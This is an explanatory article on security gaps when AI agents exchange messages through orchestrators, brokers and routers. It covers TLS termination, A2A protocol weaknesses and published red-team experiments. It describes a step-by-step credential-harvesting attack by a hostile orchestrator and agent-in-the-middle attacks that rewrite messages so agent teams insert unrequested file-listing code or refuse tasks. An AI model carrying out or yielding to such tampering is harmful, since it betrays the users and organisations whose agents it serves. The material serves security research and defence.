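# Trust in orchestrators and message brokers between AI agents: plaintext after TLS termination and the end-to-end security problem

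## How a party between agents comes to hold their messages in plaintext

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as a web search, a shell command or a bank transfer, and other software carries them out. Developers increasingly run several agents together, and these agents need to exchange tasks and results. Often they send everything through a central service instead of connecting to each other directly. Encryption protects the connections to and from that service, but inside it the messages are in plaintext, or readable form. Whoever runs the service, or breaks into it, can read and alter them.

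This problem is much older than AI and also affects mail servers and web proxies. It is more serious with agents because a message between them is often an instruction, which the receiving program may carry out before a person sees it. An intermediary here is any party on the path between two communicating ends. Three kinds are relevant, and they differ in how much of a message they need to read.

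### Orchestrators, brokers and routers

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several LLM instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. In a hierarchical system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task, instructs the other agents and combines their results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), its main agent edits files itself and sends out subagents to search a large codebase, and each subagent returns only condensed findings. If one subagent discovers something that another needs, the finding has to go through the orchestrator, which must recognize that it matters and forward it. Details often go missing after several such handoffs.

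*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes this layout as a hub with spokes and a single point of control, and adds that the subordinate agents generally do not see the full task. This weakens security, because an agent that sees only its own part of the work has little to compare a strange instruction against. The orchestrator has to read everything, because it cannot split or summarize a text without access to the words.

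A message broker only receives, queues and delivers messages. Agents publish messages under a topic, and the broker delivers them to the agents that subscribe to that topic. MQTT, a common protocol for such services, treats the body of a message as an "opaque binary blob", in the words of the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body. This means that the protocol attaches no meaning to the bytes, which may still be readable if nobody has encrypted them. A broker needs only the addressing data, so it could deliver an encrypted body just as well as a readable one. However, some systems use an LLM to decide where a message should go, and a broker of that sort has to read the message, much as an orchestrator does.

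The third kind, an LLM API router, sits between an agent and the companies that serve the models. It gives customers one address and one key for many providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the router does with each request: it authenticates the caller, picks an account with a model provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response and records the usage for billing. This work requires a few labels and counts, and rarely the prompt itself, but in the usual design the router holds the entire exchange in plaintext.

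Products mix these roles. *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026), for instance, describes a fixed team of agents that exchange messages as peers, but through a shared hub.

### Four cryptographic tools

If a purchasing agent sends "pay invoice 17, 400 euros" through an orchestrator to a payment agent, four tools can protect the message, each in a different way.

Encryption turns a message into ciphertext that only a holder of the right key can decrypt, but it does not by itself reveal tampering. With some ciphers, an attacker can flip bits in the ciphertext to change an amount in the message without reading it. Modern protocols therefore use authenticated encryption, which makes the receiver reject any altered ciphertext.

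The security chapter of the MQTT standard, which Solace's *5 Security (non-normative)* reproduces, suggests that applications include hash values in their messages to protect the contents on the network and in storage. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a message, and changing an amount in the message from 400 to 401 produces a completely different one. Including the hash catches accidental damage, but computing a hash requires no key, so an intermediary that changes the amount on purpose can attach a new hash, and the receiver's check will pass.

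A message authentication code (MAC) fixes this weakness with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Only someone with the key can compute a valid code. If only the purchasing agent and the payment agent have the key, the orchestrator cannot change the amount without the payment agent detecting it. However, the payment agent could have computed the same code, so the code cannot prove to an auditor that the message came from the purchasing agent.

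The purchasing agent creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A secure signature scheme must prevent attackers from producing a valid signature on a new message, even if they can obtain signatures on other messages they choose. Signing does not hide a message's contents, and the signature stays valid if someone resends the message.

### One TLS session, step by step

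Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, combines these tools to protect a connection. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the 2026 edition of the standard, describes the exchange. With the purchasing agent as client and the orchestrator as server, a typical session runs as follows.

1. The purchasing agent sends a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a key made for this one connection.
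2. The orchestrator replies with its own choice of settings and its own key share. From the two shares both sides compute the same secret keys. An eavesdropper who has copied both shares cannot. Everything from here on travels encrypted.
3. The orchestrator sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. It adds a signature over the whole handshake, made with the matching private key, and a MAC over the handshake as well. The purchasing agent checks all of these.
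4. If the orchestrator has asked for it, the purchasing agent now sends a certificate and a signature of its own. This optional step makes the session mutual TLS. Without it, only the server has proved its identity.
5. The purchasing agent sends its own MAC over the handshake, and the two sides exchange data in records, each under authenticated encryption.

The result is a channel whose data only the endpoints can see and nobody else can modify without detection, even if an attacker has complete control of the network. (The length of the data remains visible unless the endpoints pad it.) Rescorla uses "endpoints" to mean the client and the server of a single connection. In this session, those are the purchasing agent and the orchestrator, not the payment agent.

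### Two sessions and a gap between them

When the record arrives, the orchestrator decrypts it, at the point called TLS termination. The words "pay invoice 17, 400 euros" are now in its memory as plaintext. To pass them on, the orchestrator opens a second session, this time as the client, and encrypts the text again under new keys unrelated to the first set.

Assume the best case, with mutual TLS on both sides. The three parties then stand as follows.

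| Party | What it has verified | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | The orchestrator's identity | Whether the payment agent received the message, and in what wording |
| Orchestrator | The identity of each agent, and that the message arrived as the purchasing agent sent it | Whether the payment agent acted on what it received |
| Payment agent | The orchestrator's identity, and that the message arrived as the orchestrator sent it | Whether the purchasing agent wrote the message, or any message |

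This is hop-by-hop security, in which each connection has its own protection and the message is in plaintext at every stop. With end-to-end security, the original sender would apply the protection and only the final receiver would remove or check it.

One example is Agent Mesh, a product from the company Solace that connects agents through a broker. Solace's *Configuring TLS* lists three separate places to set up TLS: traffic from browsers and command-line tools into the system, the link between the agent software and the broker, and outgoing calls to login services, LLM providers and tool servers. An operator can configure any subset of these. For the broker link, the address prefix "tcps://" turns TLS on and "tcp://" leaves it off. The agent software checks the broker's certificate, while the broker identifies the agent by username and password. The product does not currently offer mutual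 TLS on that link. Adding it would give the broker stronger evidence of who is connecting, but the agent receiving a message through the broker would still have no evidence from it of who wrote the message.

A payment agent that receives orders through a broker relies on the broker to control which programs can publish them. OASIS notes in version 5.0 of its MQTT standard that clients of one server have a "transitive trust relationship" with other clients that may publish on the same topics. If the broker lets the wrong program publish payment orders, the agent still receives them through a valid TLS session.

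### Reading, changing, withholding, repeating

*Object Security for Constrained RESTful Environments (OSCORE)* (Selander, Mattsson and colleagues, 2019) describes the consequences of TLS termination in a protocol for small networked devices. Proxies in that protocol require TLS to end with them. A proxy therefore gets the data it needs for its job, but it can also read or alter any part of a message, and inject, delete or reorder traffic. The orchestrator in the invoice example can do the same.

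The orchestrator handles all of the company's invoices and can read them. One invoice reveals little, but together they show what the company buys, from whom and at what price. The orchestrator can also copy them without leaving a trace at either end.

An orchestrator that holds a payment order in plaintext can change 400 euros to 4,000 or substitute a different bank account. The second TLS session, between the orchestrator and the payment agent, then protects the altered message. The payment agent's integrity check succeeds because the orchestrator computed the values that the check relies on. The orchestrator can invent an entire payment order in the same way.

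The intermediary can withhold the message and tell the purchasing agent that the payment went through. Neither TLS session shows an error, because the first delivered its data correctly and the second never had any data to deliver. The same failure can happen without malice. Anthropic warns builders of broker-based systems that when a router misclassifies or drops an event, the system fails silently, handling nothing but not crashing. A delay is less severe but may be enough to cause a missed deadline.

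Finally, the orchestrator can repeat the message, so that the payment agent pays the 400 euros twice. TLS numbers its records, so the receiver rejects a captured record that an outsider replays within a session. But when the orchestrator sends the text again, the second copy is a new record with a new number, so TLS accepts it. Only the payment agent can catch the repetition, by keeping a list of the invoices it has already paid.

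An attacker on the network is in a much weaker position than an intermediary. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that such an attacker must first defeat the channel by breaking the cipher, forging a certificate or hijacking routes. Otherwise, the attacker can only observe the sizes and times of messages or cut the connection, and both sides will notice a cut. An intermediary doesn't need to defeat the channel, because the user configured the agent to connect to it and it decrypts messages with keys it holds legitimately. Luo and colleagues studied routers between agents and models, and they describe a silent expansion of trust in which the user agrees to let the router read traffic in order to forward it, and the router gains the power to decide what the agent will execute. In their setting, the danger lies mostly in the model's responses, which may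 contain tool calls, or structured commands for the agent to run. Xie and colleagues observe that the agent cannot tell from outside whether a router has passed on the provider's exact response or a substitute.

TLS therefore would not prevent intermediaries from abusing their position. Whether they commonly do so would have to be measured.

### What a hub puts at risk

Ten agents form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If each pair has its own direct connection, an attacker who takes over one connection can read one pair's messages, and an attacker who takes over one agent can read the messages of nine pairs. If the agents communicate through a hub that holds plaintext, an attacker who takes over the hub can read the messages of all 45 pairs. Similarly, a broken connection stops communication for one pair, a crashed agent for nine, and a failed hub for all 45.

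The proportions get worse as systems grow, and recent systems have grown large. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| What the attacker controls | Pairs exposed among 10 agents | Pairs exposed among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One direct connection | 1 | 1 |
| One agent | 9 (20%) | 999 (0.2%) |
| A hub with plaintext | 45 (100%) | 499,500 (100%) |

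People build hubs anyway because they need far fewer links. Connecting 1,000 agents directly would take 499,500 links to set up and secure, against 1,000 with a hub. The table also counts only damage, not likelihood. Suppose that each of 45 direct links has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the rest, and that a hub also has a 1% chance. Leaving aside the agents and their links to the hub, the expected number of exposed pairs per year is 0.45 in both designs. But the hub has a 1% chance each year of exposing all 45 pairs together, while the chance of losing all 45 direct links in the same year is 10⁻⁹⁰. A company that can defend one hub far better than 45 links may reasonably choose the hub, accepting that a single compromise would expose every pair.

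Anthropic's team of 1,000 used a shared database, and Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns presents shared storage as a way to remove the intermediary. That description is fair for the flow of work, because no coordinator has to forward anything and the other agents carry on when one of them stops. It is less convincing for secrecy and integrity, because whoever controls the database can read and rewrite every entry, just as whoever controls the hub can read and rewrite every message it forwards.

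### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave the general reason why protecting each hop falls short. They argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the ends of the communication. A network by itself can provide only an incomplete version of such a function, though that version may still be worth having because it improves performance.

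"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a file that has to get from computer A to computer B undamaged. The network might corrupt it, but so might the disk, the memory or a faulty copying routine on either machine. A perfect network would remove only the first of these threats. In the paper's solution, B writes the file to disk, reads it back, computes a checksum (a short value calculated from the contents) and sends the checksum to A. A compares it with the checksum of the original and starts again if the two differ. With this check in place, a better network reduces the number of repeats but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

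"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made the network reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data between buffers, and the checksums still passed on every hop. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings. An orchestrator between two TLS sessions likewise holds data that neither session protects, and it can change that data deliberately as well as by accident.

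Saltzer and colleagues made three points about encryption by the transmission system. Users must trust the system with the keys, the data is in the clear after it reaches the target machine and before it reaches the application, and the application must still check who sent the message. They were thinking of networks that encrypt on behalf of the programs attached to them, whereas TLS runs between the programs themselves. But all three points apply again when an intermediary is at one end of the TLS session, because the intermediary has the keys and the plaintext, and the payment agent still has no proof of who ordered the payment.

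"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" makes two further points that apply to the power to withhold or repeat messages. A network's receipt for a delivered message is of little use to an application, which needs an "I did it" from the program that was supposed to act. And when an application sends a request twice, the network treats the two as different messages, so only the application can recognize the duplicate.

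Protecting single hops is still useful. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives whole only about 37% of the time, so with a check at the ends alone, most transfers would have to be repeated. Some reliability in the lower layers reduces those repeats. TLS on each hop helps in a similar way, since it shuts out everyone else on the network and leaves only the intermediaries to worry about.

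The argument also depends on choosing the ends correctly, which Saltzer and colleagues admitted can take some care. In a live telephone call, the ends are two people who can ask each other to repeat a word, so the network should deliver sound quickly, even at some loss of accuracy. If the same speech is recorded as a voice message, the receiving end is a storage system and the listener cannot ask for a repeat, so accuracy is worth a delay. Some twenty years later, Reed, Saltzer and Clark wrote in *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments* that such arguments impose a structure on the space of possible designs but do not solve the design problem.

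Here, an endpoint is any party that must read or write the content of a message to do its job, which is a broader definition than the TLS standard's. When two agents communicate through a broker, the agents are the endpoints, and the broker needs only an address. When an agent uses a router to reach a model provider, the agent and the provider are the endpoints, although the router needs some fields for forwarding and billing.

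An orchestrator may only relay one message but need to read the next. If it forwards "pay invoice 17, 400 euros" word for word, it is acting as a broker for that message, and the two agents could hide the text from it without affecting delivery. If the purchasing agent instead writes "settle this month's supplier bills, but stay within budget", the orchestrator looks up the bills, finds that invoice 17 is due and composes the payment order itself. It is then the intended reader of the purchasing agent's message and the author of the payment order. If the purchasing agent encrypted its message so that only the payment agent could open it, the orchestrator could not do this work.

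## What the agent protocols promise: evidence from their specifications

When an orchestrator only relays a payment order, the purchasing agent and the payment agent could protect the order themselves. They would need a protocol that specifies where to put a signature in the message and how to state who first gave the instruction. Agent2Agent (A2A) is the natural protocol to check, because agents from different companies use it to find each other and hand over tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and the Linux Foundation has governed it since June 2025.

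Protocol specifications use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations that developers may set aside for a good reason, and "MAY" for options. If none of these rules blocks an attack, a product can comply fully and still be open to it. Reading a specification can therefore reveal a weakness in products that nobody has tested or even written yet, but not how many developers have fixed it on their own or how often attackers exploit it. *A2A Protocol*, an unsigned wiki page, reports that the US National Vulnerability Database listed no flaws in A2A as of May 2026. This is weak reassurance, because the database mainly covers faults in particular products rather than omissions in a design.

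### Cards, tasks and credentials

In A2A, the client is the agent that assigns a task, and the server is the agent that accepts it. An orchestrator between two agents is a server to one and a client to the other. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* covers the exchange between one client and one server, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The client fetches the server's agent card, a text file that lists the agent's name, skills, network addresses and accepted login methods.
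2. The client obtains a credential by some route outside the protocol. Depending on the card, this may be an API key, a password or token, or a certificate for mutual TLS.
3. The client sends a message over HTTPS. The credential travels in the header of the web request, outside the message itself, and the server must check it on every request.
4. The server replies at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "failed". Two of the states pause the task, one because the server needs more input and the other because it needs an authorization.
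5. The server returns its results as artifacts, which can be text, files or structured data.

HTTPS is required in production, but checking the server's certificate is only recommended. A client that skips the check may have an encrypted connection to an impostor.

Signatures appear only in the agent card, where they are optional. The *card signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, explains that anyone who can substitute a false card can direct calls to another machine or remove a login requirement. TLS protects the card only during the download, whereas a signature stays with it in caches and registries. In AG2, developers have to switch on both signing and checking. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's development kits already contain functions for both, so little work remains. The signature protects only the card, and the messages that follow have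 no such signature.

### How far the protection reaches

Published descriptions of A2A disagree about whether it protects messages end to end. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) says the protocol provides end-to-end encryption and integrity, and *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) says RSA signatures ensure the integrity of its messages. But *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026) describes A2A authentication as strictly hop-by-hop, and *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) finds no integrity fields for messages, their parts or artifacts.

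The text of version 1.0 of the A2A specification supports the two later papers. A message has eight fields: its own identifier, the identifiers of its context and task, a role, the content, metadata, a list of extensions and references to other tasks. It has no signature, hash, sequence number or expiry time. The role field, which supposedly identifies the sender, has only two meaningful values, "user" and "agent", and these show only whether the message went from client to server or the reverse. Google's 2025 version already kept identity out of the messages and left it to the web connection, and the project's guide for companies, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, describes the same arrangement.

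The claim of end-to-end encryption is defensible only when two agents connect directly and nothing between them terminates TLS, because the encrypted connection then runs all the way from the message's sender to its recipient. When an orchestrator or gateway sits between them, A2A's own rules offer little protection against the intermediary's four powers.

| Power of the intermediary | What A2A 1.0 provides | Why it falls short |
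|---|---|---|
| Reading | Encryption of each connection | The intermediary decrypts the message |
| Changing | Integrity checks on each connection | The original sender adds no signature |
| Withholding | Task states that the client can query | The client queries the intermediary, which can report a false state |
| Repeating | A message identifier that the server may use to spot duplicates | The check is optional, and the intermediary can assign a new identifier |

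Even without an attacker, a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss status updates, and the specification forbids developers from relying on messages to deliver critical information.

Developers can add some of the missing protection through A2A extensions, which place extra data in a message's metadata that could include a signature. However, a server that doesn't support the requested version of an extension should ignore it and continue, unless the server's card marks the extension as required. Two agents therefore gain protection only if both have agreed on the extension beforehand. Other projects address different gaps. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) separates what A2A 1.0.1 specifies about authorization from what it leaves to developers, and presents a verifiable credential, the Agent Badge, as a way to establish who an agent is.

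The specification recommends protecting one kind of content, credentials, across a whole chain of agents. If agents pass credentials inside their messages, it advises encrypting any sensitive ones so that only the agent that asked for them can read them. It also advises binding credentials to that agent so that no other agent can use them. The most thorough study of the protocol so far treats whether agents can follow this advice as a central question.

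### Eleven gaps in a fully compliant system

Lotfi and colleagues looked for flaws that would remain even if every party followed all MUST and SHOULD rules and turned on every optional safeguard, including card signatures. Their attacker is an authenticated participant who sends only valid messages and may be a client, a server or an intermediary acting as both.

They first had an LLM break version 1.0.0 of the specification into 929 statements and check each against the source text. The pipeline used the 283 statements that described states or changes of state to build a finite-state machine, a map of every state an exchange can be in and every event that moves it to another. The map had 37 states and 76 transitions after duplicates were removed. The LLM then searched it for weaknesses, such as a sensitive step without an authorization check. A candidate counted as a vulnerability only if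 an attacker could reach it through valid transitions, it violated a security goal stated in the specification, and no rule of any grade prevented it.

Five searches produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They accepted 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule already blocked the attack. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of the 15 candidates reviewed by hand were genuine, a precision of 73.3%.

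The map seems to have been essential. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the specification and asked to find attacks, it proposed nine, and all of them failed the same verification.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a search finds. At a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%. That recall can refer only to the candidates that the searches produced, because nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, and the searches may well have missed some. When the researchers ran the first stages of their pipeline on 14 other protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. The reviewers were also judging their own system's output, so an outside review would add confidence. The reported flaws are easier to trust than the coverage, since anyone can check a cited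 rule in about 15 minutes.

| Stage of the exchange | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Unproven claims about skills; weak rules on which card-signing keys to trust |
| Starting a task | Entry into another client's conversation |
| Carrying out the task | Streamed updates that leak after revocation of access; no integrity check across the pieces of an artifact; race conditions during concurrent access; unverified addresses for notifications |
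| Pausing the task | Authorization that grows beyond its intended scope; multi-hop identity loss; deadlock when agents delegate in a circle; no time limit on a pause |

A server can send a long artifact in pieces. Each piece has one flag showing whether it continues an earlier piece and another showing whether it is the last. But no field holds a count or a hash of the whole, so an intermediary can drop a middle piece without breaking the format.

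The conversation flaw concerns contexts, which group several tasks so that an agent can draw on what came before. Any authenticated client that has a context's identifier can start a new task in it, and the server may then answer using another client's history. An orchestrator sees the identifier of every context it relays. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the authorization rules protect tasks but not contexts. This is open to dispute, because the A2A specification requires an authorization check on every operation and applies its limits to "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. However, its list of operations that need such limits omits sending a message, which is how this attack begins.

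### How an intermediary collects credentials

Multi-hop identity loss is the finding closest to the problem of trusting orchestrators. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to have invoice 17 paid, and an attacker controls the orchestrator. The attack Lotfi and colleagues describe would then work like this.

1. The employee logs in to the purchasing agent, which hands the task to the orchestrator under its own credential. The message has no standard field for the employee's identity.
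2. The orchestrator hands the task to the payment agent, again under its own credential. The payment agent can verify the orchestrator but nobody behind it.
3. The payment agent needs access to the company's bank account, so it pauses its task and requests an authorization.
4. The orchestrator pauses its own task in the same way, and the request moves back to the purchasing agent and then to the employee. It may include an explanation in free text, but no field identifies the agent that first asked or the number of agents in between.
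5. The employee sees a request that appears to come from the purchasing agent and obtains an access token from the bank. The protocol gives the bank no information about the chain either.
6. The token travels back through the orchestrator, which keeps a copy and forwards the original. The payment goes through, and nobody has a reason to investigate.

The orchestrator can now use its copy of the credential for purposes the employee never approved, for as long as the bank accepts it. It can also collect more credentials in later tasks without forging any messages.

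An obvious objection is that A2A by default sends credentials directly to the agent that needs them, outside its messages, so an orchestrator that never handles the token cannot copy it. Agents must arrange separately to pass credentials along the chain, and the specification then recommends binding each credential to the agent that requested it. The researchers assumed that everyone follows the recommendations, so a stolen copy should be useless.

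They reply that nobody can follow this recommendation across several hops, because the protocol never identifies the requesting agent. The purchasing agent has dealt only with the orchestrator, so it has no reliable way to learn which agent should receive the token or whose key to bind it to. This argument is convincing for agents from different organizations that meet for the first time. A company that runs the entire chain could avoid the problem by giving its purchasing agent the payment agent's public key in advance, but the protection would then come from the company's own configuration rather than from the protocol.

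The proposed remedy is a signed record of the original requester and each delegation, which would accompany the request for authorization. The token would be valid only at a named service and only for the holder of a particular key. To test the logic, the researchers modelled the delegation chain in TLA+, a language for describing a design so that software can search its possible states for violations. The search found a violation with A2A's existing protections but none with the signed record. This is good evidence about the design, but not about how well any product would implement it.

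Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they rate most severe, identity loss and the conversation flaw, to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with them on changes to the specification. A quick patch will probably not be enough, because under A2A's versioning rules a patch release such as 1.0.1 does not affect compatibility between products. A new required field would therefore have to wait for a larger release.

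### ACP, CORAL and signatures that a sender may omit

Other protocols handle message integrity differently. In November 2025, Louck and colleagues compared A2A with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and CORAL, using a list of 14 vulnerability types. They assumed that some intermediaries are merely curious and others malicious, and that attackers can intercept traffic, replay access tokens and falsify metadata.

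They tested CORAL's official software and an ACP system they built with a development kit, but they judged A2A only from published literature. That may explain the mistaken statement about RSA signatures. The A2A specification is better evidence than their comparison on tampering and replay in that protocol.

CORAL passes messages through a central server and uses a blockchain for identity and payments. In the tests, it validated messages well and kept sessions separate, but the gateway that sends agents live updates did not properly control who could connect or what they could do. This fault was in the software, so reading CORAL's design would not have revealed it. Louck and colleagues also describe CORAL's traffic as end-to-end encrypted, over ordinary web connections. But a central server manages the conversations, so encrypting only those connections would leave the messages readable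 on that server, as in A2A.

Unlike A2A, ACP includes signatures on the parts of a message in its design, but it makes them optional. The researchers found that attackers could tamper with messages and extract data in configurations that did not enforce these signatures.

An optional signature offers weak protection because a receiver that also accepts unsigned messages cannot tell whether a missing signature was removed or never existed. Suppose the payment agent takes orders from twenty agents, and only five of them sign. The purchasing agent, one of the five, signs "pay invoice 17, 400 euros". The orchestrator changes the amount to 4,000 and deletes the signature. The altered order looks like it came from one of the fifteen agents that never sign, so the payment agent pays it. The signature would have helped only if the payment agent rejected unsigned orders from the purchasing agent and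 could reliably tell which agent an unsigned order came from. If the protocol made signatures compulsory, every receiver could reject any unsigned message.

A2A's agent cards have the same weakness. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can remove a card's signature and the client will still accept the card. A card may also give the URL of the key that verifies its signature, so an attacker who replaces the card can sign the false version and link to a matching key. Lotfi and colleagues therefore want clients to take keys only from sources they already trust.

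Louck and colleagues recommend combining CORAL's architecture with mandatory signatures on every message, which ACP could have required. The signatures would protect against tampering but not replay. To prevent replay, the signed content would also need a unique number or an expiry time that the receiver checks.

In August 2025, before the comparison appeared, ACP's developers announced that they would merge it into A2A and wind down their own work on it. Version 1.0 of A2A has no equivalent of ACP's message signatures, so developers who switched and still want them have to build them as an extension.

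## What altered messages do: evidence from laboratory attacks

Under A2A, an orchestrator can rewrite a payment order, but the payment agent might find the amount odd, or a third agent might object. Only an experiment can show whether the alteration changes the outcome. Since early 2025, several research groups have run such experiments, changing only the messages between agents and leaving the agents' instructions, models and tools intact.

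Most of these groups simulated the interception by running all the agents themselves and using their own code to replace messages before the receiver read them. They didn't have to break into a broker, so the results show what can happen once someone holds the intermediary's position, which an orchestrator's operator has from the start. They don't measure how often anyone abuses that position. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test tasks in which the attacker reached the goal. Because each group chose its own tasks and goals, rates are hard to compare across experiments.

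### One agent's inbox

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the agent-in-the-middle attack, which changes messages between agents without compromising the agents themselves. The attacker is deliberately limited to reading and replacing the messages that arrive at one agent, the victim. It knows the task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

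An LLM outside the team carries out the attack. Each time a message arrives for the victim, this LLM reads it, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and sends the victim a new instruction. The victim then replies in its own words, and its reply spreads the damage to the other agents.

The researchers built small teams with AutoGen and CAMEL, two software frameworks for agents that converse. By default every agent, including the attacker's, ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They connected the agents in four ways:

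- a chain of three agents, each passing its work to the next
- a tree with two parents, each of which received a summary from two children
- a complete network of three agents that could all talk to each other
- a random network of four agents, with new connections for every task

The teams answered biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and wrote short programs for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python exercises. In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker wanted the exam team to submit the letter four places after the correct one, so that A became E, and the programming team to add a function that listed the files and folders in the computer's user directory. In the other version, the attacker wanted the team to refuse the task.

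The targeted attack succeeded in 40.7% to 98.5% of tasks, depending on the task, the framework and the structure. Its success rate was at least 73.1% on programming tasks and ranged from 40.7% to 93.1% on the exam. The refusal attack succeeded in 63.8% to 99.3% of tasks.

He and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap between code and exam answers. The other agents accept a program with an extra function because the requested function still works, whereas a changed answer contradicts the reasoning they have just read. The contradiction was unusually obvious in this experiment, because MMLU questions offer only the options A to D and the attacker wanted a letter from E to H. The exam figures therefore measure how readily a team follows a strange instruction more than how easily it believes a plausible error.

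The same reasoning applies to the invoice example. If the orchestrator changes the amount on invoice 17, the new figure conflicts with the invoice, but if it adds an order to a supplier that no other agent has looked at, the order doesn't conflict with anything.

An, Li and colleagues (2026) also found programming tasks more vulnerable than mathematics tasks in *ACIArena*, a broader test of 1,356 cases on six multi-agent systems. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, attempts to make a system do something its user had not asked for succeeded in 20.3% to 100% of programming tasks, but only 7.1% to 28.0% of mathematics tasks. They point out that a machine will execute the code, and that extra lines are hard to spot in a long, structured program. However, their figures combine altered messages with poisoned inputs and hostile agents, so they do not isolate the effect of an intermediary.

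He and colleagues also wrote the attacker's instructions at three levels of persuasiveness. On the exam in AutoGen's complete network, the attack's success rate rose from 13.6% at the lowest level to 43.9% at the highest, which is the level used in all their main results. Success evidently depended on how well the attacker persuaded the victim to cooperate.

The position of the targeted agent mattered even more. When the attacker intercepted messages to the third and last speaker in that network instead of the second, success rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In AutoGen's tree, intercepting messages to a parent instead of a child raised success from 40.7% to 67.4%.

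The researchers also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing systems whose agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next without monitoring or correction, and the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of tasks whichever agent's inbox the attacker controlled. In ChatDev, the attack succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of tasks through the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for every phase, and of these four agents, only the chief technology officer and the programmer help write code. A narrowly defined role can evidently contain an altered message, at least until the message reaches an agent whose job is to produce what the attacker wants.

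### From one inbox to a hub

An orchestrator has much more power than this attacker. It handles every inbox, so it can alter the last message as easily as the first. If two agents compare notes to settle a doubt, the notes also pass through the orchestrator, which can alter them to match. Often it doesn't need to persuade any agent, because an orchestrator that assembles the final program can insert the extra function itself. The rates above are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for a hostile orchestrator in the same setting.

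*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gives some direct evidence about how an agent's position affects an attack. In networks of six agents, a hostile agent succeeded in 65% of cases at the hub of a star, 33% in a complete network and 24% at the edge of a star, averaged over six model families. Because the agent itself was hostile, these figures support the point about hubs but do not measure the effect of altered messages.

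In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) altered messages on one channel at a time, where a channel is one agent's messages to one other agent. They had an LLM replace the messages with relevant but false information, then repeated the task with the next channel. One test system handled refunds, exchanges and warranty claims for a shop. In an example from the paper, this system correctly denied a request but approved it when the database agent's report was changed. An attack counted as a success only if the system got the task right without it.

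In this customer service system, the attacks' average success rate ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a mesh, where every agent talks to every other. In a debate among identical agents, it reached at most about 7%. The attacks worked better in customer service because each agent holds records or powers that the others lack, so the supervisor cannot check the messages it receives. The debating agents have all read the same question and can correct each other. Companies that split work among specialized agents, each with access to its own data, will mostly resemble the customer service system.

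In customer service, the most consequential fifth of the channels also accounted for 59% of the successful attacks. When the researchers corrupted several channels at once, attacks succeeded 35% of the time with two randomly chosen channels, 39% with three and 50% with five. With two channels chosen for their predicted importance, the rate was 48%. An attacker with access to a single channel may well have an unimportant one, but an attacker who controls a hub can choose among all of them.

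These rates are much lower than those for the agent-in-the-middle attack, partly because Li and colleagues averaged over every channel, including the unimportant ones. Their altered messages also contained false facts, which other agents can dispute, whereas He and colleagues sent forceful instructions and refined them after each exchange.

### How well the results repeat

In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the agent-in-the-middle attack to test a defense that sends each message over several routes. They worked from the attack's published description because the original code was not public. Their runs without the defense serve as a partial replication. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters. Like the original researchers, they simulated the interception, in their case within a single program.

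The result for code held up in AutoGen, where the attack succeeded on 100% of programming tasks in all four structures. In MetaGPT, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded on 90% of HumanEval tasks and 100% of MBPP tasks. The attack was less successful in CAMEL this time, with success rates between 16.4% and 59.1% on programming tasks.

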